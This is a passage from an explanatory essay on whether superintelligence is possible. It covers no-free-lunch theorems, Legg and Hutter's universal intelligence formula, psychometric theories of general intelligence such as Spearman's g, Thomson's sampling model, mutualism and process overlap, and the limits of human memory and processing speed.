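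Goldfeder and colleagues use the theorem to argue that no system could satisfy a definition of AGI that covers everything computable, because no single algorithm is best for every problem. They also argue that a system that spends finite energy on a few tasks should outperform one that spreads the same energy over infinitely many, since the energy available for each task would shrink towards zero. They cite the theorem again to support their view that the system that folds proteins should be separate from the one that folds laundry.

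According to the no free lunch theorem, a human, an octopus and a random guesser perform equally well when averaged over all possible functions. If this showed that humans lack general intelligence, as Chollet argues, it would also show that they are no better than a random guesser at solving problems, which nobody believes. The theorem can't distinguish specialised minds from general ones, because it gives them all the same score. It does show that a method succeeds by suiting the problems it meets, but the range of those problems can be very wide.

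The energy argument is separate from the theorem, which would hold even for a searcher with unlimited computing power. The energy argument assumes that every task needs its own share of the energy. But a child who learns long multiplication can multiply any two numbers without having studied that pair. When tasks share a method, the energy needed to learn them does not grow with their number.

The theorem also doesn't imply anything about proteins and laundry. It concerns an average over all functions, so one system could still be best at two particular tasks, just as starting at C was best for all four functions in the drug example. Their other argument for specialists, that tasks can compete for a model's capacity, is stronger.

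### Replies from a world with patterns

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) that we live in a "low-entropy universe", meaning one with many patterns, so how anyone would perform in a universe without patterns does not matter. He also quoted the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who called the theorem trivial because it means only that nobody can beat brute-force search on random problems. Aaronson thought that citing it to show the limits of AI was "not a promising sign".

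Yudkowsky's main example is predicting coin flips when the coin may be biased. After M heads and N tails, Laplace's rule of succession gives the probability of heads on the next flip as (M + 1) / (M + N + 2). That is 1/2 before any flips, 5/6 after four heads and no tails, and about 2/3 after 150 heads and 75 tails. Someone who treats every sequence of flips as equally likely would still say 1/2 after a thousand heads in a row, because on that assumption past flips give no information about future ones.

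He then orders some predictors by how general they are:

- A rule that always gives heads a probability of 0.73 is ideal for a coin with exactly that bias and poor for most others.
- Laplace's rule does almost as well on that coin after a couple of hundred flips, and it adapts to a coin with any other bias.
- A person can also spot a repeating pattern such as heads, tails, tails, where Laplace's rule would only settle on one third for heads.
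- Solomonoff induction, an idealised method, considers every sequence that a program could generate and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. It would find any pattern that a short program can produce, but nobody could carry it out in full.

In Yudkowsky's example, Laplace's rule loses little accuracy by being general. Even on a fair coin, where there is nothing to learn, it soon predicts close to one half. He applies the same idea to animals, arguing that human brains must solve a more general problem than octopus brains do, because people can work on the Moon and an octopus cannot. Evolution never prepared people for the Moon, but they can work there because it follows the same physical regularities as the Earth.

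However, the existence of patterns doesn't by itself justify any particular method. Wolpert and Macready agreed that real problems are never spread evenly over all functions, but warned that a method gains from this only if it reflects the pattern that is actually there. They proved that the methods still perform equally well when averaged over all possible patterns. Someone who knows only that the world has some pattern therefore has no reason to climb hills rather than descend them.

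The reply to Chollet therefore also needs the premise that minds and machines have some information about which patterns occur. They do, because evolution shaped brains in this world and developers train AI systems on data from it. Laplace's rule assumes that the future will resemble the past, and nobody can prove this without relying on past experience, as the philosopher David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century. But everyone assumes this, including people who doubt AI. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls the opposite assumption, that any observation is equally possible at any point, "absurd when applied to any real world situations".

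Goldblum and colleagues tested how much pattern real data contain. A file has a pattern if a short program can reproduce it, which is almost never true of a random file. They proved that if a large enough dataset has random labels, then with high probability no model of limited size can predict them appreciably better than guessing. They then used trained neural networks to compress the labels of real datasets, including images and tables, and most of the labels compressed well.

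Goldblum and colleagues took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on adverts, rearranged them to look like images, and fed them to networks designed for vision. The networks learned the real labels more readily than random ones, although the tables had no spatial layout. GPT-3 assigned higher probability to simple number sequences than to complicated ones, and so did untrained language models. Goldblum and colleagues concluded that quite different kinds of data tend to have simple structure, so one learning method can work on many of them. They also found that a system can choose among several methods by testing each on held-back data, with little loss of accuracy.

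Everitt and colleagues replaced the assumption that all functions are equally likely with one that gives more weight to functions with short programs. Some search methods then did better than others, but the advantage was limited. Under weak conditions, no method that a computer can run finds the best value much faster than random search does. One reason is that some simple functions contain no clues to where their best value is. A function that is 0 everywhere except at one point is easy to describe, but a searcher can find that point only by trying one point after another. On problems of this kind, such as cracking a password, a very intelligent machine would have little advantage over a person apart from testing faster.

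### One number for intelligence

If some problems matter more than others, a mathematician could weight them, add up an agent's results and rank all possible minds on a single scale. That is what Legg and Hutter did in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They collected definitions by psychologists and summed them up as follows: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that acts, such as a person or a program. An environment is whatever it interacts with, such as a game, and it returns observations and a numerical reward. Their formula is:

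Υ(π) = the sum, over every environment μ in E, of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π (pi) is the agent, meaning the rule by which it chooses its next action from everything that has happened so far.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- μ (mu) is one of those environments.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment, which lies between 0 and 1.
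- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment, which halves with each extra bit of complexity.

Legg and Hutter could not weight all environments equally, because there are infinitely many, so they gave simpler ones more weight. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 30-bit program has a weight of about one billionth. Legg and Hutter justified favouring simple environments by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, people say 10, though a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects this appeal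 to Occam's razor. The weights do reflect a choice about how much each problem should count, and no theorem requires that choice.

Some of the resulting rankings look sensible. Deep Blue scores very low because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many and the program can do nothing else. A simple agent that records which action has brought the most reward after each observation scores higher. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter devised, scores highest. It considers every computable environment it might be in, weights each as in the formula, revises the weights as it gains experience, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI cannot be built, because no program can calculate K in general.

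Legg and Hutter were unsure how well people would score on their formula. Much of the brain is set up to handle information from human senses, so they wondered whether people might score no higher than some learning algorithms. This makes the formula a doubtful guide to superintelligence. A machine could greatly outdo people at medicine, engineering and persuasion and score almost no higher, because those fields take many bits to describe and the formula gives them little weight.

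### The reference machine and the ranking

The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. In a language with a built-in command for chess, the program for chess is one word long. Legg and Hutter fix the language by choosing a reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Switching to another machine changes K, the length of the shortest program, by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates between the two machines. That bound is good enough for many purposes, but an environment's weight is 2^−K, so a 100-bit translator could change the weight by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30.

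Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that the ranking of agents could change with the machine, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machines were simple. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Hutter examined the worst case and concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective".

One of their short proofs starts with the first move of AIXI, built with any reference machine. If that move is left, they define an environment in which moving left first brings a reward of 0 forever, and any other first move brings the highest possible reward forever. A computer could easily simulate this environment, so it belongs in the sum. They then choose a measure that gives it 99.9% of the total weight. Under this measure, AIXI scores at most 0.001, while any agent that starts by moving right scores at least 0.999.

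They also proved that for any computable agent, even one that does nothing, some measure gives it a score very close to the maximum. Such a measure puts a large weight on an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows a chosen routine, but never gives any reward again once the agent departs from it. An agent built on the same weights would follow the routine, however silly, because departing from it would risk all future reward.

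These measures are contrived, and Leike and Hutter call the machines behind them unnatural. Their proofs do not show that sensible choices of machine would reverse the order of a person and a mouse, for example, but nobody has managed to define a sensible choice. Markus Müller had earlier tried to identify the most natural machines by studying how easily different machines can simulate one another, but this approach did not single any out. Requiring a short translator to some standard machine does not solve the problem, because someone still has to choose the standard.

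Two minds could be ranked without weights if one were at least as good as the other at everything and better at something, but Leike and Hutter proved that this never happens across all computable environments. Wherever two agents first act differently, there is an environment that rewards one of them forever and the other never. Ranking minds therefore requires choosing which problems count. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence does this by referring to "domains of interest", which makes it less exact than Legg and Hutter's formula but closer to what people want to know.

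### What a Turing machine can do with unlimited time

Hassabis argued that brains could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, because they are approximate Turing machines, The Decoder reported. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with a fixed set of rules and an unlimited tape for notes. Some Turing machines are universal, meaning they can run any other Turing machine's program. Hassabis did not claim that brains are universally intelligent in Legg and Hutter's sense.

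A person with enough paper can run any program by hand, and is universal in this sense. Someone who had never played chess could choose moves by working through a chess engine's code. If the engine needs ten billion steps to choose a move, and the person completes one step per second without sleeping, the move will take more than 300 years. The move would be excellent, but we wouldn't say this person plays chess well, because they would run out of time on the first move of any real game.

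The universality theorem guarantees only that the move will come eventually. It sets no limit on the time or paper needed, so two universal systems can differ in speed and usefulness by any factor. The theorem would hold for both a person and a machine that did a century of that person's research in an afternoon, so it does not support the idea that nothing could greatly surpass people. How much extra speed helps, however, depends on the type of problem.

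Universality concerns running a program that someone has already written, but Hassabis spoke of learning, which means finding the program. One way to find it is to try every program in order of length. There are about 10^30 programs of 100 bits, roughly the length of a dozen typed characters, and a computer that tested a billion billion of them per second would need about 40,000 years. Legg and Hutter had already remarked that solving a problem in the very long run may take little intelligence, since one can try a vast number of solutions. They thought intelligence lay in adapting as quickly as the problem allows. By that standard, "given enough time" leaves out the speed of adaptation, which Hassabis needs to measure.

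More computing power would not always be enough either. AIXI has unlimited computing power by definition, but Leike and Hutter showed that with bad initial weights it can repeat a mediocre routine forever because it never tries the better alternatives. Hassabis listed data as a condition, but a learner has to collect some kinds of data itself. What a mind learns depends on its starting assumptions and on what it tries, and two universal machines can differ greatly in both.

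### Every conceivable problem and the problems that occur

The theorems rule out a solver that is best at every conceivable problem. Superintelligence would therefore be impossible if it meant being at least as good as every rival at everything conceivable. The theorems also show that an agent's score over all computable environments depends on the weights someone chooses for those environments.

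But a machine does not need to be the best at everything to far outperform people on the problems they care about. In 2017, AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from Google DeepMind, taught itself in three days to play far better than any human. Averaged over all possible functions, it was still no better than a human or a player who moved at random. This did not matter, because nearly all of those functions are patternless tables that never come up. Similarly, a machine could outperform people in medicine, law and engineering while doing worse than them on problems that nobody will ever have.

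Whether one method could lead in all three fields depends on how much the fields have in common. The compression experiments of Goldblum and colleagues suggest that very different datasets all tend to have simple structure, but their tasks were mostly classifying images and rows of tables, which is very different from running a hospital. The theorems leave open whether a single learning method could serve nearly every human field or each field needs its own.

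## What test scores show about one ability or many in people

One way to find out whether fields such as medicine, law and engineering draw on a common ability is to give many people many kinds of mental test. Psychologists have done this for more than a century. They agree that people who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on the others, but they disagree about why.

### Spearman's correlations

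In *General Intelligence* (1904), the English psychologist Charles Spearman compared how finely children could tell sensations apart with how intelligent other people judged them to be. He tested three senses and used three sets of judgements, which gave him nine correlations. A correlation ranges from −1 to 1. It is 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall in exact step, 0 when they have no linear connection, and negative when high scores on one go with low scores on the other. If there were no connection, Spearman expected about half of the nine correlations to be within 0.09 of zero and about half to be negative. All nine were positive, the smallest was 0.25, and the average was 0.38.

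Measurement error makes any real correlation look weaker, because a child who is tired or lucky on the day gets a misleading score. Spearman devised formulas to correct for this, which raised the average correlation to between 0.54 and 0.60. He found the same pattern in school subjects. Classics and French correlated at 0.83, and even the weakest pair, musical ability and telling one pitch from another, correlated at 0.40. He concluded that all mental work draws on a single general ability, along with a specific ability for each task. Psychologists call the general ability *g*.

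Spearman knew that a correlation does not reveal its cause. He wrote that two people's wealth will rise and fall together if both own shares in the same stock, but that a correlation can also come from a more complicated interaction of forces. He left it to later research to find out what the common element was.

Hundreds of studies have since confirmed that scores on different mental tests all correlate positively, a pattern known as the positive manifold. Kovacs and Conway (2016), in *Process Overlap Theory*, call it perhaps the most replicated result in psychology. The correlations vary widely. In one Scottish sample that took a standard adult intelligence test, vocabulary and general information correlated at 0.72, while repeating strings of digits and assembling puzzles correlated at 0.14.

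### From five tests to one number

Statisticians can summarise a set of correlated tests with the first principal component, the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variation among people. Suppose a large group takes five tests, and every pair of tests correlates at 0.5.

1. Rescale each test so that its average is 0 and its variance, a measure of how widely the scores spread, is 1. The five tests then have a total variance of 5.
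2. Choose a weight for each test. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, since otherwise anyone could inflate the variance by using bigger weights. These five tests are interchangeable, so the best weights are equal, at 1/√5 each.
3. Work out the variance of the sum. The five tests contribute 5, and the 20 ordered pairs of different tests contribute 0.5 each, which makes 15. Squaring the weight of 1/√5 divides this by 5, leaving 3.
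4. Compare this with the total. The first component has 3 of the 5 units of variance, or 60%.

When *k* tests all correlate with one another at *r*, the first component's share of the variance is (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*) / *k*. For five tests that correlate at 0.5, this is (1 + 4 × 0.5) / 5, or 60%. Five unrelated tests would still give a first component with 20% of the variance, so 60% is less impressive than it sounds. The share also depends on the number of tests, falling to 51% for 50 tests that correlate at 0.5.

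Factor analysis, the method Spearman began, separates what the tests share from what is peculiar to each. If every pair of tests correlates at 0.5 and one factor accounts for those correlations, each test must correlate with that factor at √0.5, or about 0.71. The factor then explains the square of that, 50% of the variance. In real sets of tests, the general factor, *g*, explains about 40% to 60%, according to Conway, Kovacs and colleagues (2021) in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*.

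Kovacs and Conway stress that *g* is a mathematical consequence of the positive manifold, the pattern of positive correlations among all the tests. Whenever this pattern holds, factor analysis can extract a general factor that correlates positively with every test. Finding *g* therefore adds no evidence for a general ability beyond those correlations, which are what a theory of intelligence has to explain.

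### Broad abilities under *g*

A single factor does not describe test scores well. Vocabulary scores correlate more strongly with reading comprehension than with the ability to mentally rotate shapes, even after allowing for *g*. In 1938 the American psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed replacing *g* with several independent "primary mental abilities", but these turned out to correlate with one another too.

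Most researchers now arrange mental abilities in a hierarchy, with individual tests at the bottom, broad abilities such as verbal knowledge and spatial ability in the middle, and *g* at the top. *g* summarises the correlations among the broad abilities. These abilities include fluid reasoning, the ability to solve new problems without relying on earlier knowledge, and crystallised intelligence, the use of knowledge and skills already learned. Kovacs and Conway report that *g* and fluid reasoning correlate at 0.93 or higher in the studies they reviewed, and that the two were statistically identical in the studies with enough participants to tell.

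That seems to favour one central ability, reasoning about unfamiliar things, which an inventor of better machines would also need. But the tests of fluid reasoning are complicated puzzles, so the factor could be close to *g* either because they measure one central ability or because they require many abilities at once.

### Thomson's dice

The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, showed that a correlation pattern like Spearman's could arise without any general ability. He started with the example of someone who throws a handful of dice and adds up the score, then rethrows half of them and adds up all the dice again. Over many repetitions, the two totals correlate at 0.5 because half of the dice keep the same values in both.

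The same thing could happen in a mind. Suppose it consists of 1,000 small, independent processes, and each person is good at some and bad at others at random. One test draws on a random 500 of them and another test draws on another random 500. On average the tests share 250 processes, half of what each one measures, so their scores correlate at 0.5. Five such tests give a first component with 60% of the variance, as in the earlier example. About 31 of the 1,000 processes would be common to all five tests. With ten tests, only about one would be, though the correlations would still be 0.5.

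*A gaggle of g's* (Tredoux, 2025) gives a general rule for how strongly two tests correlate. If one test draws on a share *p* of the mind's processes and another on a share *q*, their correlation is the square root of *p* × *q*. A test that uses 90% of the processes and one that uses 40% would therefore correlate at 0.6. Tests that use more of the processes correlate more strongly with other tests, which would explain why complicated tests are usually the most closely related to *g*.

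Thomson also tested the idea against the criterion that Spearman used to detect a general factor. He designed ten imaginary tests whose scores depended on 145 dice. Of these, 109 counted towards only one test and 36 counted towards several, but never more than five. He and his students threw the dice 5,220 times for an imaginary class of 36 boys. A general factor should give a value of 1 on Spearman's criterion, and the dice gave an average of 1.04. Thomson calculated that it would take more than 1,000 children to tell his arrangement apart from one with a real general factor.

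He wrote that the mathematics left open whether general ability was real, although he later argued that his own account was more likely.

Tredoux objects that Thomson assumed much of what he was trying to explain away. In the mature version of Thomson's theory, any process can contribute to any test, so each process is already a small part of general ability. Someone with more good processes than average will tend to do better on every test, and the total is a reasonable measure of how able they are. This is a fair point, but it shows only that a general score can be meaningful without a general mechanism. If there is one ability, someone trying to increase intelligence could raise every score by improving it. In Thomson's model, improving one process out of 1,000 would not noticeably raise any score, so they would have to improve hundreds of processes or find a change that helped them all.

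Tredoux also doubts that adding processes would be enough. The steps of a hard problem often depend on one another, and something has to divide the work and combine the results. Simply running more processes at once works only when the parts of a problem are independent.

### Abilities that help one another

In another explanation, the abilities start out unrelated and become correlated as a child grows up. van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006), in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, borrowed the idea from ecology. If some lakes have cleaner water, more fish and more kinds of plants than others, biologists do not look for a single "lake quality" that causes all three, since clean water helps the plants, and the plants help the fish. Similarly, a child with a better memory can develop better strategies for solving problems, and better strategies make memory more efficient. The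 model is known as mutualism, and its equation is:

dx_i/dt = a_i × x_i × (1 − x_i / K_i) + a_i × (the sum, over all other processes j, of M_ij × x_j) × x_i / K_i

- x_i is the current level of process *i*, such as memory or vocabulary, and dx_i/dt is how fast it is growing.
- a_i sets the speed of growth.
- K_i is the level at which the process would stop growing without help from the others.
- M_ij is how much process *j* helps process *i*.

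Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 processes each. They drew each person's limits independently, so a high limit for one process did not make a high limit for another more likely. When the processes did not help each other, the final scores did not correlate. When each process helped every other a little, with M set to 0.05, the scores correlated at about 0.5 and a single factor fitted them well. A third simulation had no help between processes but used correlated limits, which is the standard *g* explanation, and it gave almost the same results.

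In this model, two people can reach the same score even if one began with an exceptional memory and the other with an exceptional gift for language, and neither has more of any common ingredient. When processes helped each other more within groups of four (0.08) than between groups (0.02), the model produced four broad abilities with a general factor above them, so the hierarchy found in real scores is also compatible with mutualism.

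The equation can also be used to calculate exactly what happens when one ability improves. Growth stops when each process equals its own limit plus 0.05 times the sum of the others. If every limit is 3, each of the 16 processes ends at 12, because 3 + 0.05 × 15 × 12 = 12. If one limit is then raised from 3 to 4, that process ends at about 13.1 and each of the other 15 at about 12.2. Every process gains, but each of the others gains only about a sixth as much as the one whose limit was raised.

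A small increase in the amount of mutual help can produce endless growth. If M were 0.07 instead of 0.05, all the processes would keep growing instead of settling. The ecologist Robert May called this behaviour an "orgy of mutual benefaction". Van der Maas and colleagues regard it as unrealistic and avoid values of M that produce it. It resembles the runaway growth that Good predicted for machines.

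Some evidence suggests that abilities help one another. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* (2017) tested 785 people aged 14 to 25, 566 of them twice, about a year and a half apart. Those with larger vocabularies at the start gained more in abstract reasoning, and those who reasoned better gained more vocabulary. Mutualism predicted the changes better than the *g* account or the theory that people invest reasoning ability in acquiring knowledge. Kievit, Hofman and Nation (2019), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children*, found the same in 227 children aged six to eight. They also simulated data sets of the same kind and showed that, if a rival theory had been true, the method would almost always have picked it.

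These studies observed children without intervening, so a supportive home or a good school could have improved both vocabulary and reasoning. These are also only two of the many abilities that would have to help one another.

### Bottlenecks shared by many tests

Kovacs and Conway build on Thomson's idea that tests overlap and specify which processes overlap. In their process overlap theory, a test question requires processes specific to its subject, such as handling shapes or words, and general ones that control attention, such as keeping a goal in mind and ignoring distractions. Many kinds of question need the general processes, so these produce most of the correlation between unlike tests, but no single process is necessary for every question.

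The theory also differs from Thomson's in how the processes combine. Within one domain, a strong process can make up for a weak one, but strength in one domain cannot make up for failure in another. The chance of a correct answer is the product of the chances of succeeding in each domain. Suppose a spatial puzzle needs both attention and spatial skill, and a person has a 60% chance of succeeding on attention and a 90% chance on spatial skill. Their chance of solving the puzzle is 0.6 × 0.9 = 54%. Perfect spatial skill would raise this only to 60%, whereas a 90% chance of succeeding on attention would raise it to 81%.

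Attention is therefore a bottleneck, which would explain some odd findings about *g*. For example, people's slowest reactions on a simple timed task predict their *g* scores better than their fastest. Nearly everyone can react quickly now and then, but people differ in how often their attention lapses.

Kovacs and Conway (2019) conclude that IQ is an index of several specific abilities, not a measure of an underlying general one. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) explains the distinction by comparing a thermometer with an economic index. Temperature causes thermometer readings, whereas an index of company performance summarises how companies are doing but does not cause their success. On this view, raising *g* would require changing the specific abilities it summarises, just as raising a share index requires changes in the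 companies.

### What could separate the explanations

Better statistics on test scores will not by themselves settle whether people have one general ability or many. *Measuring mental capacity* compared Thomson's model with Spearman's and found them statistically indistinguishable, although they give radically different pictures of how the brain works. A one-factor model and a mutualism model in which every process helps every other equally also imply identical correlations. *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010), a set of notes on open problems, suggests looking at the scores themselves. If one factor determined people's expected scores on three tests, those scores would lie along a line when plotted in three dimensions. Thomson's model does not require this. But random error scatters real scores around the line, and the notes offer this approach only as a possibility.

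The explanations make clearer predictions about what happens when something changes one part of the mind.

| Explanation | Why scores on different tests correlate | Expected result of improving one part |
|---|---|---|
| One general ability | Every test uses it | Improving the general ability raises all scores; improving a specific skill raises only its own |
| Thomson's sampling | Tests share some of many small processes | A slight gain on every test that uses the process |
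| Mutualism | Abilities help one another to grow | A large gain in that ability, and smaller ones elsewhere over time |
| Process overlap | Many tests need the same few attention processes | Large gains on many tests if the part was a bottleneck, and little otherwise |

Damage to some areas of the brain impairs spatial ability but leaves verbal ability intact, and damage to other areas does the reverse. Kovacs and Conway argue that if people used a single ability for both vocabulary and mental rotation, an injury could not impair just one of them. Defenders of *g* can reply that the injury damaged a specific ability and spared the general one. Kovacs and Conway answer that so many abilities can be impaired separately that there is hardly any room left for a general one.

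The psychologists Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck, both defenders of *g*, argued that brain damage is also evidence against Thomson's theory. They said the theory predicts general impairment, since an injury would remove processes that many tests share. They also pointed out that remembering digits forwards and backwards should have a lot in common, yet scores on the two correlate only modestly. Van der Maas and colleagues doubt that these objections rest on solid data.

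Jensen suggested that *g* reflects a property that affects all mental operations, such as their speed, rather than being a mental process itself. He wrote that observing one person can reveal a process, but finding a factor requires observing several. His suggestion matters for superintelligence because, if it is right, speeding up the whole system could improve separate abilities together. Researchers have had limited success in finding such a property. The condition of the brain's white matter, the wiring that connects its regions, was a promising candidate but explains only about 10% of the variation in *g*.

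Each explanation may be partly right. Van der Maas and colleagues combine them in a network in which abilities help one another, some abilities are more central than others, and each test draws on several. When they fitted models to data from a standard adult intelligence test, a network of mutual help fitted better than a hierarchy with *g* at the top. This favours networks, but a better fit to one set of correlations cannot establish how any person's mind works.

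### Whether anyone can raise it

Schooling is the best-documented way of raising intelligence scores. Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine between 1955 and 1972, with different areas changing at different times. Researchers could therefore compare young men from areas that had made the change with those from areas that had not, using the tests they all took at about 19 on entering military service. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* reports an average gain of 3.7 IQ points for each extra year of schooling among more than 100,000 men. The IQ scale has an average of 100, and about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115.

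Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob pooled studies of this kind in a 2018 meta-analysis. It covered 142 estimates from 42 data sets and more than 600,000 people, according to *Education, intelligence and Alzheimer’s disease*. The result depended on the type of study:

- Studies of school starting age compare children born just before and just after the cut-off date for entering school. They are almost the same age, but one group has had a year more of school. The estimated gain was 5.23 points.
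- Studies of reforms like Norway's gave 2.06 points for an extra year of basic education.
- Studies that followed people over time and allowed for their earlier scores gave 1.20 points for a year of higher education.

*A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* disputes the smallest figure. One test measures ability imperfectly, so of two people with the same earlier score, the one who went on to university may already have been more able. Allowing for this shrinks the apparent benefit of higher education. *Education, intelligence and Alzheimer's disease* used genetic variants associated with longer schooling as a kind of natural experiment, and estimated a gain equivalent to about 2.4 points per year of schooling. This method assumes that the variants affect intelligence only through schooling, which is hard to guarantee.

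School clearly improves test performance, at least at younger ages, but it is much less clear whether it improves a general ability. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* studied people who had taken an intelligence test as children and took a varied set of tests in old age. Those with more education did better than their childhood scores predicted, but the best-fitting model linked education directly to particular skills, not to *g*. A review, *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span*, describes how schooling could still improve abilities beyond the subjects taught. Pupils may learn strategies that help with unfamiliar problems, and lessons may exercise reasoning and memory more than work or unemployment would.

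Training programmes aimed directly at general abilities have done worse. Many have people practise demanding memory or attention tasks in the hope of far transfer, which is improvement on tasks unlike those practised. In 2019 Giovanni Sala, Fernand Gobet and colleagues combined the results of earlier meta-analyses of such training. People improved on the practised tasks and similar ones, but far transfer was small. It fell to about zero when the comparison group also did something engaging, which controls for the effect of expecting to improve.

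This is evidence against the idea that strengthening one central process improves every ability. It also rules out strong mutual reinforcement between adult abilities, at least over the weeks or months that such programmes last. It is less of a problem for the mutualism model, which assumes weak reinforcement. Van der Maas and colleagues chose that assumption partly because transfer between abilities is often weak and limited to related ones. School lasts for years and exercises dozens of skills, so it could raise many scores without strengthening anything general.

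The rise in test scores over the twentieth century is further evidence on whether people have one ability or many. The rise, called the Flynn effect after James Flynn, who drew attention to it, was very uneven. Kovacs and Conway report gains of up to 15 points per generation on abstract puzzles in which people complete a pattern of shapes. At that rate, an average scorer would have been in the top sixth of the previous generation. Vocabulary and mental arithmetic scores rose only two or three points in half a century. Scores have since levelled off or fallen in some countries, including Norway.

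Vocabulary is among the tests most closely related to *g*, so a general improvement should have raised it substantially. Some defenders of *g* therefore conclude that *g* did not rise, though others dispute that. Either way, people became far better at one kind of abstract reasoning within a few generations, much too quickly for genetic change to be the cause, while other abilities that had always correlated with it barely changed. The correlations between tests also weakened as scores rose. Developers who improve one ability in a machine should not assume that others will improve with it just because they correlate across people.

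### The most able people and the end of the scale

If intelligence stopped being useful somewhere in the human range, there would be less reason to expect much from a machine with more of it. The longest-running evidence on this comes from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which the psychologist Julian Stanley began at Johns Hopkins University in 1971. It found children of about 12 or 13 who did exceptionally well on a university entrance test and followed them for decades. Even among the top 1%, those with higher scores earned more doctorates, published more research and obtained more patents. The study found no sign of a level above which extra ability made no difference.

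A higher score may also bring better teaching, more ambitious classmates and a place at a better university. Van der Maas and colleagues describe a theory by William Dickens in which such advantages compound. For example, a child who is slightly better at basketball gets more coaching and so becomes much better. This could explain part of the link between early scores and later achievement. The participants also had different interests, and a test that identifies mathematical talent is a better guide to patents than to success in every field.

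*g* explains more of the variation in scores among people of low ability than among people of high ability, a pattern that Spearman noticed. The most able people have more uneven skills, so knowing that one of them is outstanding at mathematics tells us less about their verbal skill. Process overlap can explain this. When someone's attention rarely fails, the shared bottleneck no longer holds them back, so their scores depend on their specific skills. In the earlier example, raising attention from 60% to 90% made a large difference, but raising it from 98% to 99% would make hardly any. If the pattern continued above the human range, a very capable mind would have a more uneven profile than an average person, but no study of people can show whether it continues.

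The IQ scale can't measure intelligence far beyond the human range either, because an IQ score is a rank. A score of 130 means doing better than about 98% of people, not having 30% more intelligence than someone who scores 100. A score of 200 would correspond to about one person in 76 billion, which is roughly ten times the world's population. The question of what a mind with an IQ of 1,000 could do therefore has no definite answer. Altman and Brockman used "model IQ" for a language model's skill at prediction, but that skill is not a rank within a population.

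Kovacs and Conway illustrate the same limit with the last survivor of a meteor strike. That person could still reason, remember and make mistakes, but would have no *g*, because *g* describes differences among people. A million identical copies of a machine would have no *g* for the same reason, however intelligent they were. Researchers can calculate a general factor across different AI models, but it would describe how the models differ and would not show whether any one of them has a single ability that its developers could increase.

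## Limits of human thought, and where machines have passed them

Test scores rank people against one another, so they cannot show how far ability could extend beyond the best of them. Psychologists can look for human limits more directly, for example by counting how many things people can keep in mind and timing how fast they act. In a few fields, researchers can also compare the best people with machines that have overtaken them.

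### Four items and ten bits per second

Working memory holds what a person is thinking about, such as a phone number between reading it and dialling it. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller put its capacity at seven items, plus or minus two, as *Topic Modeling the Reading and Writing Behavior of Information Foragers* (2019) recounts. In a 2001 review, Nelson Cowan lowered the figure to about four. He argued that people reach seven by repeating the items to themselves or grouping several into one, and he based his estimate on experiments that prevented both.

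In a 1997 experiment, Steven Luck and Edward Vogel showed people coloured squares for a tenth of a second, then a blank screen for about a second, then the squares again, sometimes with one colour changed. People were nearly perfect at spotting a change among up to three squares and did steadily worse as the number rose from four to twelve.

Cowan worked out how to use such results to estimate how many items a person remembers. Suppose a person remembers K of the N squares, and the experimenter marks one square in the second display and asks whether it has changed.

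- If the marked square has changed, the person notices when it is one of the K they remember, which has a probability of K/N. Otherwise they guess, and say "changed" with some probability g. The hit rate is H = K/N + (1 − K/N) × g.
- If it has not changed, they say "changed" only when they don't remember it and guess wrongly. The false alarm rate is F = (1 − K/N) × g.
- Subtracting one from the other gives H − F = K/N, so K = N × (H − F).

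Someone who sees eight squares, with a hit rate of 70% and a false alarm rate of 20%, therefore remembers 8 × (0.7 − 0.2) = 4 of them. Young adults usually score between three and five. Some researchers think people remember every square more or less vaguely, instead of storing four and losing the rest, but the practical limit is similar.

People also process information slowly. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister surveyed tasks as varied as typing, playing video games and memorising cards, and found that people process about 10 bits per second in nearly all of them. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. A fast typist produces about ten characters per second, but English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives 10 bits per second. A shuffled pack of cards can be in any of 52! orders (52 × 51 × 50 and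 so on), so its order contains about 226 bits. A memory champion who learns it in 13 seconds takes in about 17 bits per second. The eyes alone collect roughly a billion bits per second.

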